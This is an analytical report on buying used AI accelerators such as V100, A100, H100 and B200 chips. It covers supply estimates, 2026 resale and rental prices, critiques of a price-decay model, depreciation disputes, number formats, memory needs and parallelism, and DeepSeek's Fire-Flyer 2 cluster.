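Government laboratories retire large numbers of accelerators on dates they announce in advance, but what happened to Titan suggests that many of these chips may not come up for sale. Oak Ridge National Laboratory shut down Titan, once the world's fastest supercomputer, in August 2019. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020) describes how Titan's manufacturer, Cray, took it to a recycling company, which shredded most of the GPUs along with the circuit boards to recover gold and platinum. Cray kept some GPUs as spares for another system and sold only the memory for reuse.

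Cray gave practical reasons for this. Titan's GPUs came in custom packaging that made them hard to resell, and removing each one from its assembly would have cost more in labour than it was worth. Nobody wanted the whole machine either, because it used 4 to 6 megawatts on average and needed three separate cooling systems. A buyer who took only a few cabinets could have got the same performance from a smaller, newer system for less money.

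Summit, the next big machine at Oak Ridge, was a better prospect. Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024* lists 27,648 Nvidia Volta GPUs (V100s), enough for 216 copies of Cao and colleagues' 128-GPU machine. The laboratory had planned to close Summit around the start of 2024 but kept it running for most of another year. The performance tables in *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) end on 15 November 2024.

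It is unclear what happened to the GPUs after that. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024) describes shredding as part of the plan for Summit's storage drives. Drives keep their data when the power is off, but a GPU's memory does not, so there is much less security reason to destroy the GPUs. Cao and colleagues' V100s came in a similar module form, which suggests that Summit's chips could have been reused. Still, it would be a mistake to add the 27,648 GPUs to any estimate of supply without evidence that somebody offered them for sale.

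TechRadar's *200 million supercomputer will be scrapped within weeks* compared Summit with Cheyenne, a US research supercomputer the government had put up for public sale. Cheyenne shows that outsiders can sometimes buy a whole supercomputer, but it had no GPUs and would have been of little use for training. Public supercomputers are best treated as an occasional source of accelerators, since a laboratory's disposal contract may commit the parts to recycling long before outside buyers hear about them.

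### Where used chips change hands

Used accelerators reach buyers through several kinds of seller:

- Brokers match an owner with a buyer and often never hold the chips themselves. They handle many of the larger deals, and one lot may appear on several brokers' lists at once.
- Refurbishers and IT disposal companies take equipment from data centers, then test it, resell what has a market and recycle the rest. Regency Technologies, which dismantled Titan, is a company of this sort.
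- Auctions sell off public property and the assets of failed companies. The seller publishes what is in the lot, but usually offers little or no guarantee that it works.
- Online marketplaces such as eBay mostly suit buyers of single cards, servers or small batches. Cao and colleagues took their price data from eBay listings.

Counting listings or sales can overstate the supply. If three brokers advertise the same 500 A100s, adding up their offers gives 1,500. A chip that one dealer sells to another, who then sells it to a laboratory, appears as two sales.

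Compute Exchange, a New York company that already ran a marketplace for rented GPU time, opened one for used and refurbished GPUs on 17 July 2026. A buyer describes what it wants, and the company looks for a supplier, offers tests of the chips' condition before a sale, and helps with shipping and payment (Compute Exchange, 2026). The company says demand is mostly for H100s and A100s and that it has seen requests for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs.

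This is the company's own account of its business, given while announcing a new product, and it describes requests rather than supply. A customer can ask for 20,000 H100s even if fewer are for sale. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) repeats the range and attributes it to the company. It adds that chief executive Carmen Li also founded Silicon Data, which sells GPU price benchmarks, so she has a further interest in an active market. If the requests are genuine, a small buyer will be competing with cloud companies that want thousands of chips at a time.

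The date when wholesale prices first appear roughly indicates when large lots start to reach the market. The earliest batch prices Cao and colleagues could find for the V100 and A100 date from three to four years after release, because the chips were in hyperscalers' data centers until then. If the H100 follows the same pattern, wholesale trade would begin in 2025 or 2026, though strong rental demand may well delay it.

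### How many a buyer could find

The public figures stop at the stock. There is no reliable count of retirements or of used sales, so any estimate of what reaches the market has to multiply the stock by two assumed percentages:

| | A100 | H100 and H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 1.4 million | 4.3 million |
| Assumed share that owners retire or sell in a year | 5–20% | 0.5–3% |
| Assumed share of these that reaches open sale | 10–50% | 10–50% |
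| Units on open sale in a year, worldwide | 7,000–140,000 | 2,000–65,000 |
| Middle guess | about 40,000 | about 20,000 |

The high estimate of 20% a year for A100 retirements roughly assumes that every chip leaves service six years after its sale, the top of Epoch AI's range. The half a million or so sold before February 2022 would then retire over about 20 months, or 300,000 a year. The low estimate of 5% allows for the rising rents and long contracts described above. For the H100 and H200, 3% would be about 130,000 chips a year, which is high given that fewer than a million of them are three years old and many owners may be unable to sell. The shares of retired chips reaching open sale are little better than guesses. The low end assumes that owners reuse, scrap or privately sell nearly all of them, as large companies with recycling contracts might. The middle guesses assume that 10% of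 A100s and 1.5% of H100s and H200s retire each year, and that 30% of retired chips reach open sale.

The ranges span a factor of 20 or 30, and the true figures could lie outside them. They are mainly useful for ruling out very high volumes. For millions of used A100s or H100s to come up for sale each year, owners would have to give up chips that still earn money. Even hundreds of thousands would be surprising unless demand for AI computing slumped, in which case the figures for both chips could rise very quickly.

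A single buyer will get only part of this supply, because other buyers are bidding, the chips are spread over many countries, and a cluster works best when all its chips are alike. Many of the A100s on offer will not match, since the A100 comes with either 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, and as either a plug-in card or a module that needs a special board. A well-funded buyer who spent a year looking might get a tenth of the supply, or about 4,000 A100s or 2,000 H100s on the middle guesses.

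A single lot seems likely to contain a few hundred A100s, and a few thousand would be unusual. The offer of 9,600 A100s examined in a later section is probably near the upper limit. H100 lots are likely to be smaller, from a few servers up to several hundred chips. Any lot in the thousands would probably have to come from a cloud company that had failed or was replacing a whole site.

The supply of used accelerators should grow over time. A100s from 2022 will be six years old in 2028, and CoreWeave's contract ends in 2029. Nvidia's sales of the H100 and H200 peaked in 2024, so if those chips stay in service for six years, the largest group would be retired around 2030. By then, both generations will be much further behind the newest chips.

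At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in six months takes about 510 A100s, which a buyer could probably assemble from one good lot or several smaller ones. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time takes about 5,100, which is more than the middle guess for what one buyer could find in a year. The developer would therefore need an exceptionally large lot to come up at the right moment, and would have to outbid cloud companies for it.

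## Reading second-hand prices

In 2026, sellers and analysts quoted used A100s at $1,900 to $15,000 each. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 510 of them to finish in six months, so its chips would cost between $1 million and $7.7 million. Much of the spread exists because "A100" covers several products, and much of the rest because sellers ask for more than buyers pay.

### What a quoted price includes

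An A100's price depends heavily on its memory, although the 40- and 80-gigabyte versions calculate at the same speed. Cao and colleagues found the 40-gigabyte version at $1,900 on eBay in March 2026. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) cites a range of $7,000 to $9,500 for used 80-gigabyte units from the marketplace Compute Exchange in the third quarter. Buyers who want chips for inference pay heavily for memory because it lets a large model fit on fewer chips.

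A chip's form affects its price almost as much, because plug-in cards fit many ordinary servers and modules don't. One forum commenter cited by IntuitionLabs had seen 40-gigabyte modules priced as low as $2,500 in August 2026 because most people can't use them. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* mentions an eBay listing of eight A100s already on their board for $14,500, or about $1,800 each. The buyer would still have needed processors, memory, power supplies and a case. The effect is even clearer with the V100, whose 16-gigabyte modules cost about $60 each in batches, while sellers wanted $750 to $800 for a 32-gigabyte plug-in card.

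Refurbished chips cost more because someone has tested them and may guarantee them. Philpot puts refurbished 40-gigabyte A100s at about $7,800, four times the price that Cao and colleagues found. The reseller ServerMonkey offers a one-year warranty on most servers, which lapses if the buyer resells the machine. Another reseller, Alta Technologies, usually gives 90 days. Nvidia publishes no standard warranty period for data-center GPUs, so a buyer has to check each unit.

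Nearly all these figures are asking prices. IntuitionLabs could not retrieve eBay's record of completed sales, and Philpot warns that private deals can be much cheaper. In October 2026 a reseller asked $59.7 million for 9,600 A100s in complete racks, or $6,200 per chip. *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* (Tom's Hardware) valued the chips alone at about $24 million, or $2,500 each. The listing later ended without a confirmed sale, according to *IT hardware reseller lists GPUs from decommissioned Nvidia supercomputer on eBay* (Mint).

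The $15,000 at the top of the range comes from *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) by Barkr, a company that values loan collateral. The report puts A100s at $10,000 to $15,000 without giving their memory, form or condition. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), published the same month by the hardware trader Standard Mobile Company, puts them at $2,800 to $4,500. Even 80-gigabyte A100s usually cost less than Barkr's range, although Philpot found one listed at $18,900.

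| Price per A100 | Date | What was on offer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800 | Early 2026 | One of eight on a board | eBay listing in Philpot |
| $1,900 | March 2026 | 40 GB | eBay listings in Cao and colleagues |
| $2,500 | August 2026 | 40 GB module | Forum comment in IntuitionLabs |
| $2,800–4,500 | April 2026 | Unspecified | Standard Mobile Company |
| $5,800 | March 2026 | Chip only, probably 80 GB | Cao and colleagues |
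| $6,200 | October 2026 | 40 GB, in complete racks | Asking price in Tom's Hardware |
| $7,000–9,500 | Third quarter of 2026 | 80 GB | Marketplace estimate in IntuitionLabs |
| $7,800 | Early 2026 | 40 GB, refurbished | Listings in Philpot |
| $10,000–15,000 | April 2026 | Unspecified | Barkr |

### The DumpsterCluster price curve

Cao and colleagues fitted the prices they collected to a curve called a stretched exponential:

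P(t) = P₀ × exp(−(t/τ)^β)

P(t) is the price t months after release, and P₀ is the launch price. After τ (tau) months, the price has fallen to 37% of P₀. If β (beta) is 1, a chip loses the same percentage of its remaining value every month. If β is above 1, that percentage grows as the chip ages.

| Chip | Launch price | τ | β | Price in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | $10,000 | 48.3 months | 2.43 | $60 |
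| A100, 40 GB | $12,000 | 61.7 months | 4.66 | $1,900 |

On the A100 curve, the chip loses about 1% of its value a month at three years old and 12% a month by March 2026, when it is nearly six.

The R² values (a measure of fit on which 1 is the maximum) of 1.000 for the V100 and 0.9997 for the A100 prove little. There are no batch prices for the first three or four years, so each curve starts at the launch price and has only a few much later prices to match. With the starting point fixed, τ and β can be chosen to make the curve pass exactly through any two later prices, as long as each price is lower than the one before. If the launch price counts as a data point, it also dominates R², because an error of a few hundred dollars is tiny compared with $10,000.

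Such errors can still be large for a buyer. In May 2024 Cao and colleagues paid $215 for each V100, while their curve gives about $715. The A100 curve is too low. It gives about $1,000 for August 2026, when forum users were reporting $2,000 to $4,000. It also puts the A100 at under $10 by March 2028, although CoreWeave has a contract to rent A100s out into 2029. The observed prices are useful, but the formula is too unreliable for forecasting.

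### The Barkr and Silicon Data figures

Barkr publishes a monthly index of resale prices, set at 100 in July 2024. It rose to 113.9 in June 2025, fell to 105.5 in December and reached a record 118.2 in March 2026. Cao and colleagues' curve shows the A100 losing about three quarters of its value over the same 20 months.

Barkr uses a hedonic regression, which separates the effect of the GPU model on price from the effect of the month, so a month with many expensive H200s on offer isn't mistaken for a month of rising prices. But an average across models can hide a steep fall in one of them, and some of the data are asking prices from public listings, which may differ from sale prices. Barkr links the jump in March to the arrival of used Blackwell chips, which it thinks reduced the number of H100s on offer, although one would expect more supply of a better chip to make H100s cheaper.

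Lenders pay Barkr to value the GPUs that borrowers put up as collateral, so Barkr benefits if lenders come to trust this kind of collateral. Barkr also guarantees its valuations, with backing from the reinsurer Munich Re, so it has some reason not to set them too high.

Silicon Data, a price-data company, reports residual values, which are current prices as a percentage of launch prices. In September 2026 it put the B200 at 158%, according to 聯合新聞網's *不折舊還愈用愈值錢！輝達B200 GPU目前殘值竟比原價高58%*. A Russian report, *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin*, adds that the A100 had fallen to about 25% and that the H100 had lost less than half its price. Cao and colleagues give the A100's launch price as $12,000, so 25% is about $3,000, close to most quotes for the 40-gigabyte version.

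Silicon Data also says that both older chips are worth far more than they would be under straight-line depreciation, which spreads the purchase price evenly over a fixed period, in this case three or five years. An A100 from 2020 would have reached zero on both schedules by 2025, so any resale price would be higher. The H100 result is more informative because a four-year-old chip would have 20% of its value left on the five-year schedule.

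Silicon Data sells its figures to hedge funds, asset managers and other investors, according to Neudata's *Silicon Data*. Carmen Li, who runs both Silicon Data and Compute Exchange, describes used GPUs "certified, refurbished by us and our partners" in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*. Her interest in selling used GPUs doesn't make Silicon Data's figures wrong, but it is a reason for buyers to check them against actual quotes. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (July 2026) finds that lenders still have no good reference for a GPU's residual value.

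### The dispute over how fast chips lose value

Suppose a company buys a server for $300,000. If it spreads the cost over six years, it records an expense of $50,000 a year. Using three years instead raises the annual expense to $100,000 and lowers reported profit. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argues that hyperscalers spread the cost of equipment over five or six years when its economic life is two or three. Philpot reports Burry's estimate that the industry will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Burry has bought options that pay out if Nvidia's shares fall.

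The companies disagree about how quickly to depreciate servers. In 2025 Meta lengthened its depreciation schedule for most servers to 5.5 years, which cut that year's expense by $2.9 billion. Amazon shortened the schedule for some of its servers from six years to five.

Nvidia's answer is that chips which leave frontier training find buyers who use them for inference and other work. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, examined this argument in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. He concluded that three things would have to be true for resale to justify the long schedules:

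- There are enough buyers to absorb the old chips at meaningful prices.
- New chips do not arrive faster than the second-hand market can absorb the old ones.
- Rents for older chips are high enough to show real demand.

Kshirsagar thought the market failed on all three. On rents, he cited a fall in the H100's hourly price from over $8 to $2.10 by December 2025, with the A100 at $1.35. He took these prices to be little more than running costs. But electricity for an H100 would cost only 14 cents an hour if the chip and its share of the server and cooling used 1.4 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Space, staff and network equipment could account for a good deal more.

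Rents then recovered. A one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by IntuitionLabs. By October 2026, H100 rents were 35% higher than in January and H200 rents were 160% higher, according to data from Ornn, another price tracker, in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors in November that customers renewing multiyear Hopper rentals had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). The market therefore met the condition on rents for most of 2026.

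It is harder to tell whether there are enough buyers. Used A100s and H100s kept selling in 2026, but probably only tens of thousands of each came up for sale. If owners tried to sell millions, prices could be much lower. The condition on new supply had an early test in November, when a change in US export rules suddenly put more Blackwell capacity on the market.

So far, H100 prices are evidence against Burry's argument. On a six-year depreciation schedule, an H100 bought for $30,000 would be worth $15,000 after three years, and Compute Exchange's range for used H100s started at $16,000. However, his argument also covers a much larger number of chips that their owners have not yet sold.

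Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in October that GPUs people had expected to last four years would probably last eight or more, according to Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*. CoreWeave points to its long A100 contract. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open-weight models extends the useful life of older chips. A smaller actor that waits to buy will find cheap, plentiful chips if Burry is right, and continued scarcity if CoreWeave is right.

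### Why resale prices and rents move apart

In principle, a used chip is worth the rent it can earn over the rest of its life, minus the cost of running it. Hourly rents change quickly with spare capacity, while hardware buyers have to think several years ahead. Barkr found that H100 rents fell 60–70% from their 2024 peak while its resale index rose to a record. It attributes part of the difference to buyers who will pay extra for control over their hardware and independence from outside providers. A firm that fears losing cloud access has the same motive, so it may be bidding against others who will also pay more than the chip's rental value.

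Rental prices also cover much more than the chip. In September 2026 the cloud company RunPod charged $1.59 an hour for an A100, according to IntuitionLabs. At that price, an A100 rented for 70% of the year would bring in about $9,750, more than most used A100s cost. Anyone with an empty data hall that already has power could recover the purchase price very quickly, but few people have one. Barkr values a server much more highly in a working data center with secure power than in a warehouse. Loose chips are cheap partly because the buyer still has to find servers, space and power for them.

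Rents are also easier to measure, because an hour on an H100 is a fairly standard product, whereas used chips differ in age, form and condition. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly weighted average of prices from clouds and marketplaces, combined with surveys of contract prices.

Quoted hourly rents can make renting look easier than it is. TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200* reports that start-ups that once reserved capacity for a year increasingly had to commit to three years and pay 30–40% in advance. For a small firm, such a contract can be nearly as large a commitment as buying used machines.

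### The rest of the server and the memory shortage

A server needs ordinary memory as well as the memory built into its GPUs. According to Philpot, prices for server memory and storage rose sharply from late 2025 because AI companies were buying so much of both.

Cao and colleagues' costs show the effect. In 2024 their 128-GPU machine cost about $32,000, with roughly $25,600 for V100s at about $200 each and around $6,400 for everything else. By March 2026 the same machine would have cost $22,000, with only $7,680 for the GPUs and about $14,300 for the other parts, which had more than doubled in price. Cao and colleagues don't explain the increase, but the machine holds about 4,000 gigabytes of ordinary memory, so a rise of $2 per gigabyte would account for all of it.

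For the cheapest chips, the rest of the server now costs more than the GPUs. The effect is smaller for an A100 server. Each node in the 9,600-chip offer has a terabyte of memory, which at $5 per gigabyte would add about $640 per GPU, a quarter of the price of a $2,500 chip. A complete used server with its memory installed may therefore be worth more than the combined price of its GPUs. Barkr found that eight-GPU nodes sell about four times faster than single plug-in cards.

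### Prices in October and November 2026

Rents were still high in October, though estimates of the increase differed. Ornn's data showed B200 rents up 120% since January, while Silicon Data's showed them up only 30% by mid-September, from $4.40 to $5.73 an hour.

In November the US government moved to stop Asian data centers from renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Operators who had counted on those customers began offering their capacity to US buyers. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the rental price of a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. A year earlier it was $4.55.

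The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* gives more detail from that report. Server sellers were cutting prices, and an executive at an inference company said that multiyear rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks. On-demand B200 rents fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, then recovered slightly.

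财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026) reports that SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 to $10–12 per GPU-hour, though Elon Musk said that large training clusters were still getting more expensive. It also attributes the weaker demand to higher financing costs and delays in building data centers. Burry commented that if the reports were true, the fall had only begun. However, 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？* reports that in early December, three companies that publish rental indices all found prices fairly stable.

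There is less evidence on resale. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), a reposted market commentary, quotes a Goldman Sachs note saying that an unusual number of B300s already in service had appeared on the second-hand market. NDTV Profit's *Is Nvidia RTX 5090 Scalping Bubble Bursting?* reports that the price of Nvidia's top consumer card fell 21% in two weeks, but consumer cards are a different market. None of these figures covers used A100s or H100s.

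Rental prices for Blackwell chips have probably passed a peak, but it is too early to say that used prices for older chips have started to fall. If cheap B300s stay on the market for several months, some buyers will choose them over H100s, and H100 prices should fall. That possibility gives a buyer without a deadline a good reason to wait.

### Price ranges for a buyer

The price ranges below are estimates for late 2026, outside China. They include a chip and its share of a working server, but not the building or the power supply. Only the V100 range includes the network between nodes.

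| Chip | Price per chip in a working node | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | $170–400 | 0.13 | $1,300–3,100 |
| A100, 40 GB | $3,000–6,000 | 0.32 | $9,400–19,000 |
| A100, 80 GB | $6,500–11,000 | 0.32 | $20,000–34,000 |
| H100, 80 GB | $19,000–30,000 | 1 | $19,000–30,000 |
| B200 | $50,000–75,000 | 2.5 | $20,000–30,000 |

The low V100 figure is Cao and colleagues' $22,000 divided by 128, and the high one allows for more expensive memory and a seller's margin. The V100 has no fast 8-bit mode, so its H100-equivalent is based on 16-bit speeds. The 40-gigabyte A100 range runs from Tom's Hardware's estimate for the main parts of the 9,600-chip system to just under the system's asking price. The 80-gigabyte range adds a share of the server's price to the chip prices given earlier.

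The bottom of the H100 range comes from Philpot's figure of $150,000 to $180,000 for a used eight-GPU server. The top comes from a sample quote of $243,400 for a new node on Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, a marketplace site that labels its prices illustrative. The B200 range is the least certain. It starts a little above Stoa's $43,860 for a chip alone and ends at the $75,000 per chip that Cao and colleagues give for a new system. Rubin is too new to have much of a used market.

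Only the V100 and the 40-gigabyte A100, the chips with the least memory, are clearly cheaper than the H100 for the same peak speed. An 80-gigabyte A100 costs about as much per H100-equivalent as an H100, so a buyer who needs the extra memory gets no discount for buying an older chip. The 510 A100s needed for a 10²⁴ FLOP run would cost $1.5 million to $3.1 million with 40 gigabytes each, or $3.3 million to $5.6 million with 80.

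Several mistakes can make these prices look more certain, or more favourable, than they are:

- **Counting one figure twice.** The $7,800 refurbished A100 and the $50,000 peak price for an H100 appear in both Philpot and IntuitionLabs, which took them from the trade press. Two guides that agree may have a single source.
- **Using old quotes.** The $4,500 that IntuitionLabs gives for a 40-gigabyte A100 card dates from April 2025.
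- **Mixing countries.** A100 servers fetched up to $82,000 in China in June 2026, as James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, because export controls make them scarce there.
- **Trusting a single price for new machines.** A new B300 server costs $500,000 to $600,000 in the US according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, but $770,000 to $1.2 million according to Freedom Bunker. The saving from buying used can double or disappear depending on which figure a seller picks.
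- **Multiplying one cheap listing by several hundred.** A buyer who finds eight A100s at $1,800 each may have to pay far more for the next 500.

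## Calculating how much training an older chip can do

Matching the peak speed of 1,000 B200s takes about 2,300 H100s, 7,200 A100s or 18,000 V100s. This difference in speed is the first part of an older chip's performance penalty, meaning the extra chips, time, energy and engineering needed for the same training run. The rest depends on how much of a model fits in each chip's memory, how fast the chips exchange data, how much electricity they use, and whether current software still runs on them.

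### Chip specifications

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Peak speed, 8-bit floating-point | None | None | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| Peak speed, 4-bit floating-point | None | None | None | 9,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 16 or 32 | 40 or 80 | 80 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 1,555 or 2,039 | 3,350 | 8,000 |
| Links within a node, both directions (GB/s) | 300 | 600 | 900 | 1,800 |
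| Maximum power (watts) | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |

The V100 figures come from Nvidia (2019), and most of the A100 and H100 figures come from Nvidia's datasheets. The B200's speeds and power come from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*. All these figures are for the module form of each chip. Plug-in cards have lower power limits and usually run more slowly.

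Datasheets often list speeds twice as high as these. Nvidia's H100 datasheet gives 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, but that applies only to sparse calculations, in which half of a model's numbers are zero and the chip skips them. Ordinary training doesn't produce models like that. Comparing the H100's sparse figure with the A100's ordinary one makes the H100 look 6.3 times as fast, when the real ratio is 3.2.

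Other sources differ in small ways. Cao and colleagues list the B200 with 192 gigabytes of memory, but Nvidia's eight-chip server has 1,440 gigabytes, or 180 per chip. They also list the 80-gigabyte A100 with the memory bandwidth of the 40-gigabyte version. Nvidia also sells a larger system, the GB200, with a version of the Blackwell chip that is about 11% faster than the B200 at 16 bits.

In its server datasheet, Nvidia (2024) projects that a B200 will train a very large mixture-of-experts model three times as fast as an H100, although its peak throughput is only 2.3 times as high. The projection comes from the seller and assumes clusters of 32,768 chips, where faster links and memory help a great deal. A buyer comparing clusters of a few hundred chips can't count on the extra gain.

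Old chips compare better on memory bandwidth than on peak speed. The 18,000 V100s that match 1,000 B200s in peak speed can together read from memory twice as fast. An old chip therefore tends to spend less of its time waiting for its own memory, which should help its utilization.

### Why number formats widen the gap

Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, so Nvidia has added less precise number formats with almost every generation. According to Nvidia, the V100's generation supported 16-bit training, the H100's added 8-bit floating-point numbers, and Blackwell added 4-bit ones.

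A floating-point number has separate bits for its size and for its digits, so it can represent both very large and very small values. Training needs this range because the corrections to a model's parameters vary enormously in size. The A100's figure of 624 trillion operations a second is for its 8-bit mode, which handles only whole numbers. It is useful for inference but of little use for ordinary training.

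The table shows how many older chips match one B200 if each chip uses the least precise floating-point format it supports, but no less precise than the B200's.

| B200's format | V100s | A100s | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 18 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| 8-bit | 36 | 14 | 2.3 |
| 4-bit | 72 | 29 | 4.5 |

These are upper limits, because developers use the less precise formats only for the largest multiplications and keep the rest of the work at 16 or 32 bits. Suppose those multiplications take 70% of the time in a 16-bit run, and switching them to 8-bit numbers doubles their speed. The whole run then takes 65% as long, which makes it about 1.5 times as fast.

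Low precision can also harm the model. Tirumala and Wong (2024), two Nvidia engineers, list the problems as a narrow range of values, rounding noise, and layers that differ in how much imprecision they tolerate. Training with 8-bit numbers is well established, and DeepSeek used them for much of DeepSeek-V3's training, but training with 4-bit numbers is newer and harder. So for now, 14 A100s per B200 is probably the most pessimistic ratio a buyer needs to consider.

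The V100 is also limited at 16 bits because it supports the FP16 format but not BF16, which Nvidia introduced with the A100 and most developers now use. FP16 uses 5 bits for a number's size and can't represent positive numbers above 65,504 or below about 0.00000006. BF16 uses 8 bits for size and reaches about 3 × 10³⁸, but it stores fewer digits.

Many of the corrections in training are so small that FP16 rounds them to zero, and the model learns nothing from them. The usual remedy is loss scaling. The software multiplies the measured error by a large factor before working backwards through the model, which makes every correction larger by the same factor. It then divides the corrections by that factor before changing the parameters. If a value exceeds FP16's upper limit, the software discards that step and tries a smaller factor.

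Loss scaling works, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in 2020. But loss scaling adds another way for a run to fail, and it does not help with a model whose internal values exceed FP16's maximum of 65,504. Some open-weight models trained in BF16 have such values, so fine-tuning them on V100s may fail without changes to the code. A developer could use 32-bit numbers instead, but the V100's peak would then be 15.7 trillion FLOP/s, an eighth of its 16-bit speed.

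### Fitting a model into memory

During training, each parameter typically takes up 16 bytes of memory: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its latest correction, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages of past corrections, which the software uses to decide how large the next change should be. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs:

70 billion × 16 bytes = 1,120 gigabytes

| Chip | Minimum number of chips | Nodes of eight |
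|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | 70 | 9 |
| V100, 32 GB | 35 | 5 |
| A100, 40 GB | 28 | 4 |
| A100 or H100, 80 GB | 14 | 2 |
| B200 | 7 | 1 |

In practice a developer needs more chips than this, because the intermediate results of the calculation also take up memory. Software can discard some of them and recalculate them later, which saves memory but adds arithmetic.

Fine-tuning can take much less memory. A common method leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The original parameters then take only 2 bytes each, or 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. That fits on four 40-gigabyte A100s or nine 16-gigabyte V100s, not counting the intermediate results.

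A cluster with hundreds of old chips has plenty of memory in total. For example, 508 A100s with 40 gigabytes each have about 20,000 gigabytes, enough for 18 copies of the 70-billion-parameter model. But each copy is spread over many chips, which have to exchange data constantly.

### Dividing the work between chips

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes how DeepSeek built a cluster of about 10,000 plug-in A100s and explains the main ways to divide a training run between chips. Developers usually combine several of these methods.

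Data parallelism uses several copies of the model at once. In a refinement called sharding, each chip stores only a fraction of the parameters, corrections and averages, and fetches the rest when it needs them. This saves a lot of memory but adds network traffic.

In tensor parallelism, several chips share the work of a single layer of the model. They have to combine their partial results several times per layer, so they need very fast links. A typical 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and passes 8,192 numbers per token from each layer to the next. If eight A100s share every layer and run at 40% utilization, each has to send about 22 gigabytes per second. The A100's links within a node can send 300 gigabytes per second in each direction. If the eight chips were in eight different nodes of DeepSeek's cluster, each could send only about 3 gigabytes per second, and the exchanges would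 take seven times as long as the calculation.

Pipeline parallelism is how Cao and colleagues split a 70-billion-parameter model for inference, with a group of consecutive layers on each chip. It needs little bandwidth, but the later chips have nothing to do until the first results reach them, and the earlier ones finish first. With p stages and a batch divided into m parts, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for this fraction of the time:

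(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

Suppose that m is 64 and each chip in the memory table is one stage. Each chip would be idle for 9% of the time with seven B200s, 30% with 28 A100s, and 52% with 70 V100s. Real clusters do better because engineers use tensor parallelism inside each node to reduce the number of stages, and because better schedules fill some of the gaps. But idle time still increases with the number of chips a model needs.

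Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of traffic. The experts sit on different chips, and the software has to send each token to the right ones and bring the results back. For this reason, An and colleagues planned to give each GPU in DeepSeek's next cluster its own network card, compared with one card for every eight GPUs in their existing cluster.

### What DeepSeek achieved with cheaper A100 servers

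DeepSeek's cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, is the best publicly documented example of large-scale training on cheaper A100 hardware. Its owners designed it in 2021, when most of the models they trained had fewer than a billion parameters. They chose plug-in A100s in simple servers instead of DGX A100s, Nvidia's own eight-GPU machines.

| | Fire-Flyer 2 | DGX A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured 16-bit matrix speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 220 | 263 |
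| Average power per node in training (watts) | 2,500 | 4,200 |
| Network cards per node | 1 | 9 |
| Switches for about 10,000 GPUs | 122 | 1,320 |
| Relative cost of servers | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Relative cost of network | 350 | 4,000 |
| Relative total cost | 11,600 | 23,000 |

An and colleagues give costs only as relative figures. For half the price of a DGX cluster, DeepSeek got about 83% of the speed on matrix multiplication, the main operation in training. Each calculation also took about 30% less electricity.

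The network accounts for almost a third of the total saving. DeepSeek split the cluster into two zones of about 600 nodes each, with a few links between them, and allowed at most one job at a time to run across both. This design suits many medium-sized jobs much better than a single run on all 10,000 GPUs.

DeepSeek also had to write a lot of software. Nvidia's standard library for combining corrections moved data between nodes at only 1.6 to 4.8 gigabytes per second. Engineers from AMD and Nvidia helped trace the problem to the servers' AMD processors, which lacked a feature that speeds up transfers between a GPU and a network card. DeepSeek's replacement software, HFReduce, copied the corrections into the server's ordinary memory, added them up on the main processors, and reached 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second.

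For a 13-billion-parameter model divided into four pipeline stages, each chip has about 6.5 gigabytes of corrections to combine after every step. Combining them would take 4 seconds at the standard library's lowest speed and 0.8 seconds at HFReduce's highest. HFReduce can also do much of this work while the GPUs are still calculating.

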